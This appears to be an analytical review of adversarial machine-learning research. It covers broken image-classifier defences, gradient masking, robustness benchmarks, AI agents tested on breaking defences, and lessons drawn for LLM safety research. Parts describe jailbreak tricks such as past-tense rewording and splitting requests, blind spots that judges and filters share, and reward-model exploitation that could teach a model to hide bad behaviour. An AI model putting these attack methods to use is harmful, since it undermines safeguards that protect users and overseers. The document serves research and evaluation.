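| A very long chain of computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode | Restate the problem in other variables, so that the gradient need not pass through the chain |

They also say that something is wrong with a test if a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, if an attacker without the model's weights does better than one who has them, or if the model still classifies some images correctly when there is no limit on the size of the perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues call the general pattern hardness inversion. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so a model that seems to resist the stronger attacker better has not been tested properly.

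### Eighteen defences, then thirteen more

By July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown, in three papers, to be less robust than reported. Ten were methods for detecting attacks. The 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

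The other two used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, for which Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original results. The second kept only 15% accuracy against perturbations about half the usual size. Nine is a small sample, but nobody had picked these defences for their weakness, so the result is a fair indication of how often such papers at a leading conference were wrong.

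Researchers then began to test their defences more carefully, using adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence. Such an attack might replace the component of the defence that blocks the gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way by their developers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 recent defences from the leading machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

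Most of the 13 papers had included an adaptive attack, but not a good enough one. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser might not have caused an error. One defence kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the network's answer changes abruptly and the gradient is of little use, as the developers had intended. Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences without new techniques, and called the problem "methodological rather than technical".

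They had selected defences that illustrated different ideas, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also didn't claim that the underlying ideas were worthless. But most of the defended models fell to the accuracy of a baseline model, and the developers of all but one defence acknowledged that the attacks worked. (The remaining team did not reply.)

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack a month later in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. RobustBench adopted this suite of four attacks as its standard test. All its settings are fixed in advance, so a developer can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. The suite combines different kinds of attack because some fail badly on certain models, and because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. If two attacks each succeed on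 40 images out of 100 and have 30 of these in common, together they succeed on 50. AutoAttack made careless evaluation harder, but a fixed suite cannot adapt to a new defence, and Tramèr and colleagues had just argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Sabre

In 2024, IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that filters noise from an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Sabre's developers, Diallo and Patras, reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

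Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out that the defence paper's reported results were themselves suspicious. On a collection of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under twenty steps of PGD. The defence paper also reported 93% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.5. True robust accuracy cannot be that high, because at that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square.

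The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which applied BPDA to a filter that already had a usable gradient and so replaced that gradient with a worse one. Diallo and Patras acknowledged the break and changed the code, and Carlini broke the new version as well, a cycle that happened three times.

| Version of the code | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Removed the unnecessary BPDA | 0% |
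| Second, with rounding added | Inserted BPDA around the rounding | 0% |
| Third, May 2024 | Left out a new rounding step while computing the attack | 0% |
| Fourth, June 2024 | Put a minus sign before the attack's step size | 4% |

For the second version, Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model, because the developers had not released one. That version contained a supposedly smooth rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so its gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. In the fourth version, the supplied attack raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed its direction.

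The fourth break has become the best-known part of the story. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini played a recording of the attack, in which a one-character change (a minus sign) cut a published defence's accuracy from 92% without an attack to 5% under attack. That change broke a later release of the defence, while the originally published code needed a one-line fix, which reduced accuracy even further.

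Diallo and Patras replied to an advance copy of the criticisms. They had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input, and had left the design of new attacks to future work. They accepted the theory that made the result at a budget of 0.5 impossible, but said it did not guarantee that any attack method would find the perturbations it predicted. A particular attack may indeed miss them, but robust accuracy is supposed to describe the worst case, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.

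### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

Adversarial training has withstood attacks much better, and nearly all the lasting progress has come from improving it. The table gives leading results at 8/255. The first was measured with the twenty-step PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues, and the others with AutoAttack, which is usually a little stricter.

| Date | Robust accuracy | Developers |
|---|---|---|
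| June 2017 | 45.8% | Mądry and colleagues |
| 2019 | 59.5% | Carmon and others |
| October 2020 | 65.9% | Gowal and others |
| Early 2023 | 70.7% | Wang and others |
| Later in 2023 | 71.1% | Peng and others |
| April 2024 | 73.7% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

*Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, reports the 2020 figure and also lists a 2021 model by Gowal and others at 66.1%. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

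In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that in 2020 progress had looked roughly linear and on course for about 90% robust accuracy by 2024, but that it had since "plateaued". Progress did slow. Robust accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points a year from 2017 to October 2020, and by about 2 points a year from then to April 2024. Part of the slowdown could be because each extra point is harder to gain as accuracy rises, but the ratio of right to wrong answers also grew more slowly. It more than doubled in the first period, from 0.85 to 1.9, and rose by less than half in the second, to 2.8. "Plateaued" is still too strong for 2020 to 2024, when the share of images on which the attack could succeed fell from 34% to 26%.

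It fits the following two years better. In April 2026 the 2024 model was still first on RobustBench, with 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a 2023 model was still first, with 42.66%. The leaderboard may not include newer work, though. In September 2025 the software directory Ecosyste.ms showed no changes to RobustBench's code since March.

MeanSparse, a later entry from June 2024, seemed to do better. It modifies an already trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Applied to the leading CIFAR-10 model, it scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack that used BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. Gradient masking had therefore produced an apparent record even on the benchmark that was meant to prevent it. The benchmark's maintainers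 list both figures and rank by the lower one.

Accuracy on unaltered images also improved, from 87.3% for the 2017 network to 93.7% for the 2024 network. But *VanillaBench* found that robust CIFAR-10 models were still 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

Much current work aims to reduce the compute needed for training rather than set a new record. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) studies fast training methods that sometimes collapse partway through. The baseline method failed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs failed, and a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best published fast method. That is higher than Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 for a larger network, so modest robustness now takes considerably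 less compute.

### What more computing power could achieve

The 2024 record came from a study of whether scale alone could solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated images, in 233 combinations of network and data. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For perfect generated images, the main one is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

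where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formulas showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on data sets that were too small. A network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder scored about a point higher with the same computing power. The record model was trained on 500 million samples, mostly generated, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

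The longer forecast was that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record model. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and this one assumes that training methods don't improve. It is therefore better evidence that scaling current methods won't reach human performance than that no method will.

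To find out why accuracy should stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model. Three people labelled the altered images and got about 64% of them right on average. If they would also have labelled correctly the 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%.

The researchers combined these labels with GPT-4's and judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed their original subject. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. Without the 727 images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and human accuracy would be 96.5%.

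The three labellers all belonged to the research team, so these numbers are rough. They also measure how people handle images designed to fool a network rather than people. But the finding weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. Earlier work cited in the study found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people than attacks on ordinary ones. The benchmark may therefore become less valid as models improve, since more of the remaining "errors" will be reasonable answers. The finding also qualifies Carlini's remark to the alignment researchers that any five-year-old can solve this problem. People are far better at it than the best network, but more than a quarter of the network's apparent shortfall from 100% is due to a fault in the test.

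### A hard problem or weak evaluation

So many defences may have been broken because the problem is very hard, or because conferences rewarded papers whose claims were poorly tested. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) gives reasons of both kinds. Evaluating a defence is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. Qualified reviewers are scarce, and each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers. Developers also have little reason to attack their own defences seriously, because if they break them they have nothing to publish. Carlini did not think anyone set out to do a bad evaluation, but thought that people with limited time would not spend it on an attack that could at best produce a negative result.

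Even if reviewers rarely made mistakes, they would still accept a steady supply of broken defences. If 75 flawed papers each have a 5% chance of getting past review, a conference will accept about four. Reviewers' preferences can make this worse. Carlini had the impression that they rejected defences with modest results or a restricted threat model. When real improvements are only a point or two a year, a paper that reports a huge one is more likely to contain an error than a discovery, but reviewers are also more tempted to accept it.

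The difficulty of the problem explains the slow rise in the best results better than weak evaluation does. If weak evaluation had been the main obstacle, researchers who tested their models properly should have advanced quickly. The top entries on RobustBench had survived a strong standard test, yet they gained only about 2 points a year after 2020, largely through more data and computing power. In the talk to alignment researchers, Carlini also suggested that the chosen problem may have been too hard, since it gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and control of every pixel. The publication system is the better explanation for the many papers that claimed much better results.

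The two causes probably reinforced each other. A broken defence that stays in the literature can mislead the next researchers. Sabre's developers compared their defence with ME-Net, a similar one that was among the 13 broken in 2020. They knew about the break but neither mentioned it nor tried a similar attack on Sabre.

Progress can be measured by what the field learns as well as by robust accuracy, as Carlini proposed in his 2019 slides *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*. By that standard, the early failures were useful, because researchers learned from defences broken between 2016 and 2018 about gradient masking, the choice of loss for an attack, and attacks that transfer between models. For 2019, the slide has only question marks. A year later, Carlini reported that the 13 defences had failed in basically the same ways as earlier ones, with no deep new lesson.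 Learning therefore seems to have slowed at about the same time as gains in robust accuracy.

Machine-learning conferences mostly left attempts to break a defence until after publication. When the US government chose the AES cipher, it held an open contest that gave experts a reason to attack each design before anyone relied on it. Rival cryptographers spent about two years trying to break the candidates before the government picked a winner in 2000. It is fairer to criticise robustness research for this difference in procedure than for failing to match cryptography's results, because a classifier's answers have to match what people see, which nobody knows how to write down. A cipher's designers can use any reversible function that scrambles data thoroughly, and can repeat the scrambling more times for extra safety.

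### Whether AI models can do the checking

Carlini says a defence needs two days of checking. If an AI model could do that work, reviewers could check every submission. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can. The model receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to produce altered images that fool the defence. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original value.

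The search for defences to include in the benchmark started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Only 46 of these papers had code that could be made to run, and most of the failures were due to outdated software and missing instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the benchmark also includes 24 tidy versions written as exercises for students.

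Their agent, a language model that can run code and read the results, worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best on the real defences.

| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The overall success rate was therefore about 21%. More than half of the failures occurred before the agent had a gradient to follow, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. The exercises were much easier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 (75%), though it did worse than its successor on the real code.

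These results date from March 2025, and the models are long out of date, so 21% is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Even then, an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4. At that price, a conference could run an attack on every defence it receives, which would help with the shortage of reviewers and the developers' lack of incentive. Anyone could verify a successful attack by measuring accuracy on the altered images, but if an attack failed, it would still be unclear whether the defence was strong or the attack was weak.

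## What the case implies for redirecting AI safety research

Carlini offered this record as a "cautionary tale" in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the talk to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Carlini warned them that if they repeated the mistakes of adversarial machine learning, they could have nothing to show for their work in ten years.

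Carlini's main advice was to avoid any problem that is a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, meaning one that nobody can solve without also solving adversarial examples. Suppose a company wants a model that never explains how to build a bomb, whatever text or image a user submits. The possible images include every slightly altered photograph, so a complete solution would also have to withstand small perturbations. Carlini said there were many ways to choose a problem without this property, but did not describe any.

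Computer security offers an example. In languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) reports that decades of research on securing such programs had little success. The best solution was to write in a language that rules out these mistakes, or to spend enormous effort proving the code correct.

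Carlini still recommended testing AI systems with an adversary. If someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model is unlikely to start deceiving them by chance. Such testing can therefore be useful even if a system's safety doesn't depend on defeating every adversary.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because an image classifier may take a million continuous numbers as input, whereas a prompt may have only a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 possibilities. But he was more worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked.

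### Two papers that ask for narrower problems

Carlini and his co-authors drew a different lesson in a 2025 paper, later revised for the ICML conference as *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even the toy problem of small perturbations remains unsolved, and that the language-model problems researchers now study are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

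Jailbreaks illustrate all three difficulties. The norm limit on image perturbations rules out pointless attacks, such as swapping one picture for another. Prompts have no equivalent limit, so a user can type in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Searching for attacks is also harder, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Rando and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which people found better attacks than automated methods did. AI models have become much more capable since then, so this may no longer be true.

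Researchers must also decide whether the model's answer was harmful, and they usually use another language model as the judge. Suppose every attack produces a harmful answer, and a defence filters the answers with a classifier similar to the judge. If both miss the same 10% of harmful answers, the measured success rate will be zero, although one in ten attacks succeeded.

Other problems have become vaguer too. Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one training example, and researchers could check the result against a model retrained without that example. Now they may want a model to forget everything about bioweapons but keep its knowledge of biology, although the two overlap. Some researchers also want models that stay safe when an attacker retrains them. That attacker can change the weights as well as the input, so this is the kind of problem Carlini advised against.

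Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks and defences, real-world security and scientific understanding, and want every paper to state which one applies. A paper about security may study a vaguely defined problem if the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend a formal, well-defined sub-problem, as lp-bounded perturbations were for images. They add that if researchers can't make progress on formal problems of limited scope, they have little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

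That last step is doubtful. The standard image problem is narrow, but the attacker has the model's weights and controls every pixel. A company that runs a chatbot can keep the weights secret, filter prompts and answers, and ban users. The company's problem is harder to define but may be easier to solve well enough for practical purposes.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached a similar position. They propose dividing the robustness of language models into small problems with clear measures of success. In one, the attacker only has to make a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. In another, developers train a model to keep a key secret unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers know that at least one successful attack exists,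 so an attack algorithm that finds none has failed.

The second proposal would restore a check used by image researchers, who expected an attack without any limit to always succeed. With language models, automated attacks often fail even when the attacker may type anything and the model has no special defence, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to work on models with public weights and to compare results on shared leaderboards. They think universities lack the computing power to lead large-scale alignment work. But they think academics are freer than companies to test AI systems rigorously, because developers have to balance robustness against usefulness and safety start-ups may have defences to sell.

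The February 2025 paper includes a promise to revisit its arguments "one year or more" after publication. No retrospective seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the paper gives no final date, so one may still come.

### Objections and the 2026 revision

Rando and colleagues discuss four opposing views:

- Researchers are finally studying the right problem. They could have invented toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks that add only a prefix of fixed length, but chose to study attackers without such limits.
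- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors. A classifier must recognise guacamole but never call a cat guacamole, whereas a chatbot must simply never give instructions for a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.
- Filters and other safeguards around a model may make failures rare enough. The reply is that complex and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly.
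- Newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true in the average case, but see little improvement in the worst case.

Schwinn and colleagues raise a more specific objection to narrow problems. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, or making it more polite, was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time. People discovered these tricks after automated attacks had missed them, and a benchmark about a hidden key would probably have missed them too. Schwinn and colleagues also acknowledge that solutions to small problems may soon be obsolete because models improve so quickly.

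The 2026 version of the paper by Rando and colleagues gives opposing views their own section, but the argument and evidence are largely the same as in 2025. The main change is the title, which was previously *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The new title is stronger than the text, which warns only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". By then, Rando had moved to Anthropic from ETH Zurich, and Carlini had moved there from Google DeepMind.

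Tests published in July 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim of no progress. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These results suggest that some developers have made attacks considerably more difficult, but they do not refute the claim about the worst case, because a better attacker might still break the safeguards that held.

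### When to leave a simplified problem

The episode also suggests an opposite lesson, that researchers should leave a simplified problem once there is serious doubt about its link to the real one. Whether they should depends on how fast they can work on each problem and how much carries over. Work on the simplified problem is the better choice if

(progress on the simplified problem) × (share that carries over) > (progress from working on the real problem directly).

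If progress on the simplified problem is five times as fast, for example, more than a fifth of it has to carry over to the real problem for the simplified work to achieve more than direct work. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that little of it carried over. Rando and colleagues are more concerned that direct work achieves little, or that nobody can tell what it achieves. Both could be right, so the two lessons don't necessarily contradict each other.

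The two lessons conflict when a problem is easy to measure but its link to the real problem is uncertain. A researcher who follows Rando and colleagues has a reason to keep working on small perturbations, because the problem is well defined and still unsolved. One who follows the opposite lesson would stop, since even a complete solution might not help. For image models the second argument looks stronger, because robustness to small changes carried over poorly to other kinds of attack and progress on the benchmark slowed after 2020. The case for keeping the methods is better, since researchers have reused both adversarial training and optimised attacks on language models.

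One way to reconcile the lessons is to check regularly whether algorithms that improve attacks on the hidden-key problem also find more real jailbreaks. If several improvements in a row found no more, that would be a good reason to change the problem. Gilmer and colleagues suggested a similar test for images, in which a model is trained on some kinds of content-preserving change and tested on others it has never seen. They still wanted a score, but one that would show whether robustness carried over.

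Researchers can also move from one simplified problem to another. One proposal prompted by the 2018 critique would give an AI system noisy data about an unknown function and ask it to choose an input for which the function's value is high. The value would be negative for most inputs, and the system could abstain and score zero. This is also a toy problem, but it is closer than classifying images with altered pixels to the problem an AI system faces when it chooses actions from imperfect information about what people want.

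Carlini suggested a different criterion in the 2021 slides, writing "I don't care if a defense is robust" and asking instead "that we learn something new". By that standard, researchers could leave an unsolved, relevant problem if they no longer learn much from new papers on it. Carlini had found no deep new lesson in the defences broken in 2020, so researchers would have had reason, by the same standard, to stop proposing similar ones even if real attackers had kept to small changes.

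### Whether the 2018 critique was decisive

The critique was close to decisive against the claim that defences against small perturbations improve security in practice, and later evidence from phishing supported the critique. But researchers who wanted to understand why small perturbations cause networks to make errors had little reason to change topic, because the critics had exempted that kind of work.

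The critics' argument was less conclusive for researchers who hoped that solving the problem of small perturbations would lead to general robustness. The critics' experiment covered only one network for handwritten digits. More systematic evidence came in 2019 and 2020, making the case for leaving this research stronger than when the critics first made it.

Researchers could also satisfy the critics without changing topic. Gilmer and colleagues advised them either to model a realistic attacker or to give a better reason for studying small changes. Giving a different reason might take only a new introduction, which is far less work than modeling a new attacker. Counting the papers that kept the norm limit is therefore a poor way to measure how many researchers ignored the critique. It would be better to count the papers that still claimed to improve security without naming a system.

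In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), Catherine Olsson, who had helped to organise the contest without a perturbation limit, also distinguished research problems from real-world threats. Olsson described small-perturbation examples as "a proof of concept". They prove that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making obvious mistakes. This is a good reason to take the examples seriously, but it doesn't justify thousands more papers, because the early ones had already proved the point. A reader of the forum version suggested that researchers might privately regard the work as a research problem but present it as a practical one to get their papers accepted. If so, the critique would have told them little that was new.

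Researchers responded faster to criticism they could check by running code than to doubts about relevance. After Carlini and others broke a series of defences, adaptive attacks became standard in defence papers within about three years, while small perturbations remained the usual threat model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because adding an experiment takes much less work than changing topic. But it suggests that someone who wants to redirect a field should try to turn a doubt about relevance into a test that researchers can fail.

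### Models that supervise other models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post by Gleave and others at FAR.AI, gives a reason to study robustness even when there is no human attacker. Many alignment plans use one AI system to help train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, this training will tend to find them, even if the main model doesn't intend to deceive.

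Such errors may not disappear as models become more capable. The post describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The result is good evidence that a system can perform extremely well on average and still have serious weaknesses, though playing Go is very different from judging a language model's answers.

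The argument supports research on robustness but gives little reason to study small perturbations to images. Gleave and colleagues call norm-bounded perturbations a limited threat model and image classification a poor stand-in for advanced AI. They advise safety researchers to be selective about robustness projects, since the area is already crowded, and to favour work on realistic attackers and more capable systems.

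A distance limit does make sense when developers train a model against a reward model. Reward models can give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalise the model being trained for moving too far from its original behaviour. They can impose this limit because they control the training process, whereas an outside attacker has no reason to obey one. The distance is between the probabilities that the original and trained versions give to possible answers, so results about pixel changes of 8/255 do not apply directly.

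Gleave and colleagues were most enthusiastic about making alignment methods tolerate errors in the helper systems. For example, if a tool for inspecting a model isn't needed during training, developers can prevent the model from querying it and avoid training on its results. They can also use several independent checks, so that a model would have to fool all of them. This puts Carlini's advice into practice by reducing the need for any one helper to be robust.

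One critic of the post argued that training from human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. If people keep rating the main model's new answers, they can correct the reward model's errors as they appear. The reward model then only has to be accurate for the kinds of answer the main model currently gives, and poor robustness mainly means people must provide more ratings. The critic thought the problem was shrinking because larger models needed fewer ratings.

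One of the post's co-authors replied that the extra ratings might be too expensive, and that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might teach a model to hide it. Neither side had measurements that would settle the question. The critic's argument also depends on people recognising bad answers, which becomes less likely as models take on work that people cannot easily check.

Other critics doubt that adversarial examples are a good model of the alignment problem. An attacker searches for an input on which a classifier does badly, whereas an AI system that pursues a flawed goal chooses its own actions and has no reason to look for its own mistakes. This objection is stronger for a single system acting alone than for a main model trained against a separate reward model, because that training searches for the reward model's errors.

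### What would carry over to safety research

Researchers who moved to language models would still be drawn to easily scored problems, and some proposed remedies could strengthen that attraction. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no public code or don't belong to an established benchmark. This would make results easier to compare, but it could also make a new attack like the past-tense trick harder to publish. It could also give language-model research the same kind of fixed rules that made other threat models hard to study in image research.

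Safety researchers also have trouble explaining how an abstract problem relates to a real danger. Olsson saw this confusion in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents, where researchers may pursue a question because it is puzzling or because they expect the answer to be useful. They could avoid repeating some of the dispute over small perturbations by stating which reason applies and what evidence would change their minds.

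Pressure to publish before a PhD ends would affect safety research only at universities. A company or nonprofit can move a team to another problem without waiting for anyone to graduate, but it may have its own reasons not to, such as a product that depends on the current approach. A few managers could also move many researchers to the wrong problem at once, whereas academics are more likely to disagree and work on different problems.

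Language models also change too quickly to serve as a fixed target the way CIFAR-10 did. Companies do not always say what has changed when they update a model, so researchers may be unable to repeat a result a year later. These changes make researchers less likely to spend a decade on one benchmark, but also make it harder to build on earlier work or to notice that a line of research has stopped making progress.

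AI systems now do some safety research themselves, but people still have to give them a measurable goal. A 2026 study tested AI agents on correcting alignment failures, partly because proxies can measure success at that task. Agents could optimize a badly chosen score much faster than PhD students could. They would have no career reason to resist a change of problem, but somebody would first have to notice that the score was wrong.
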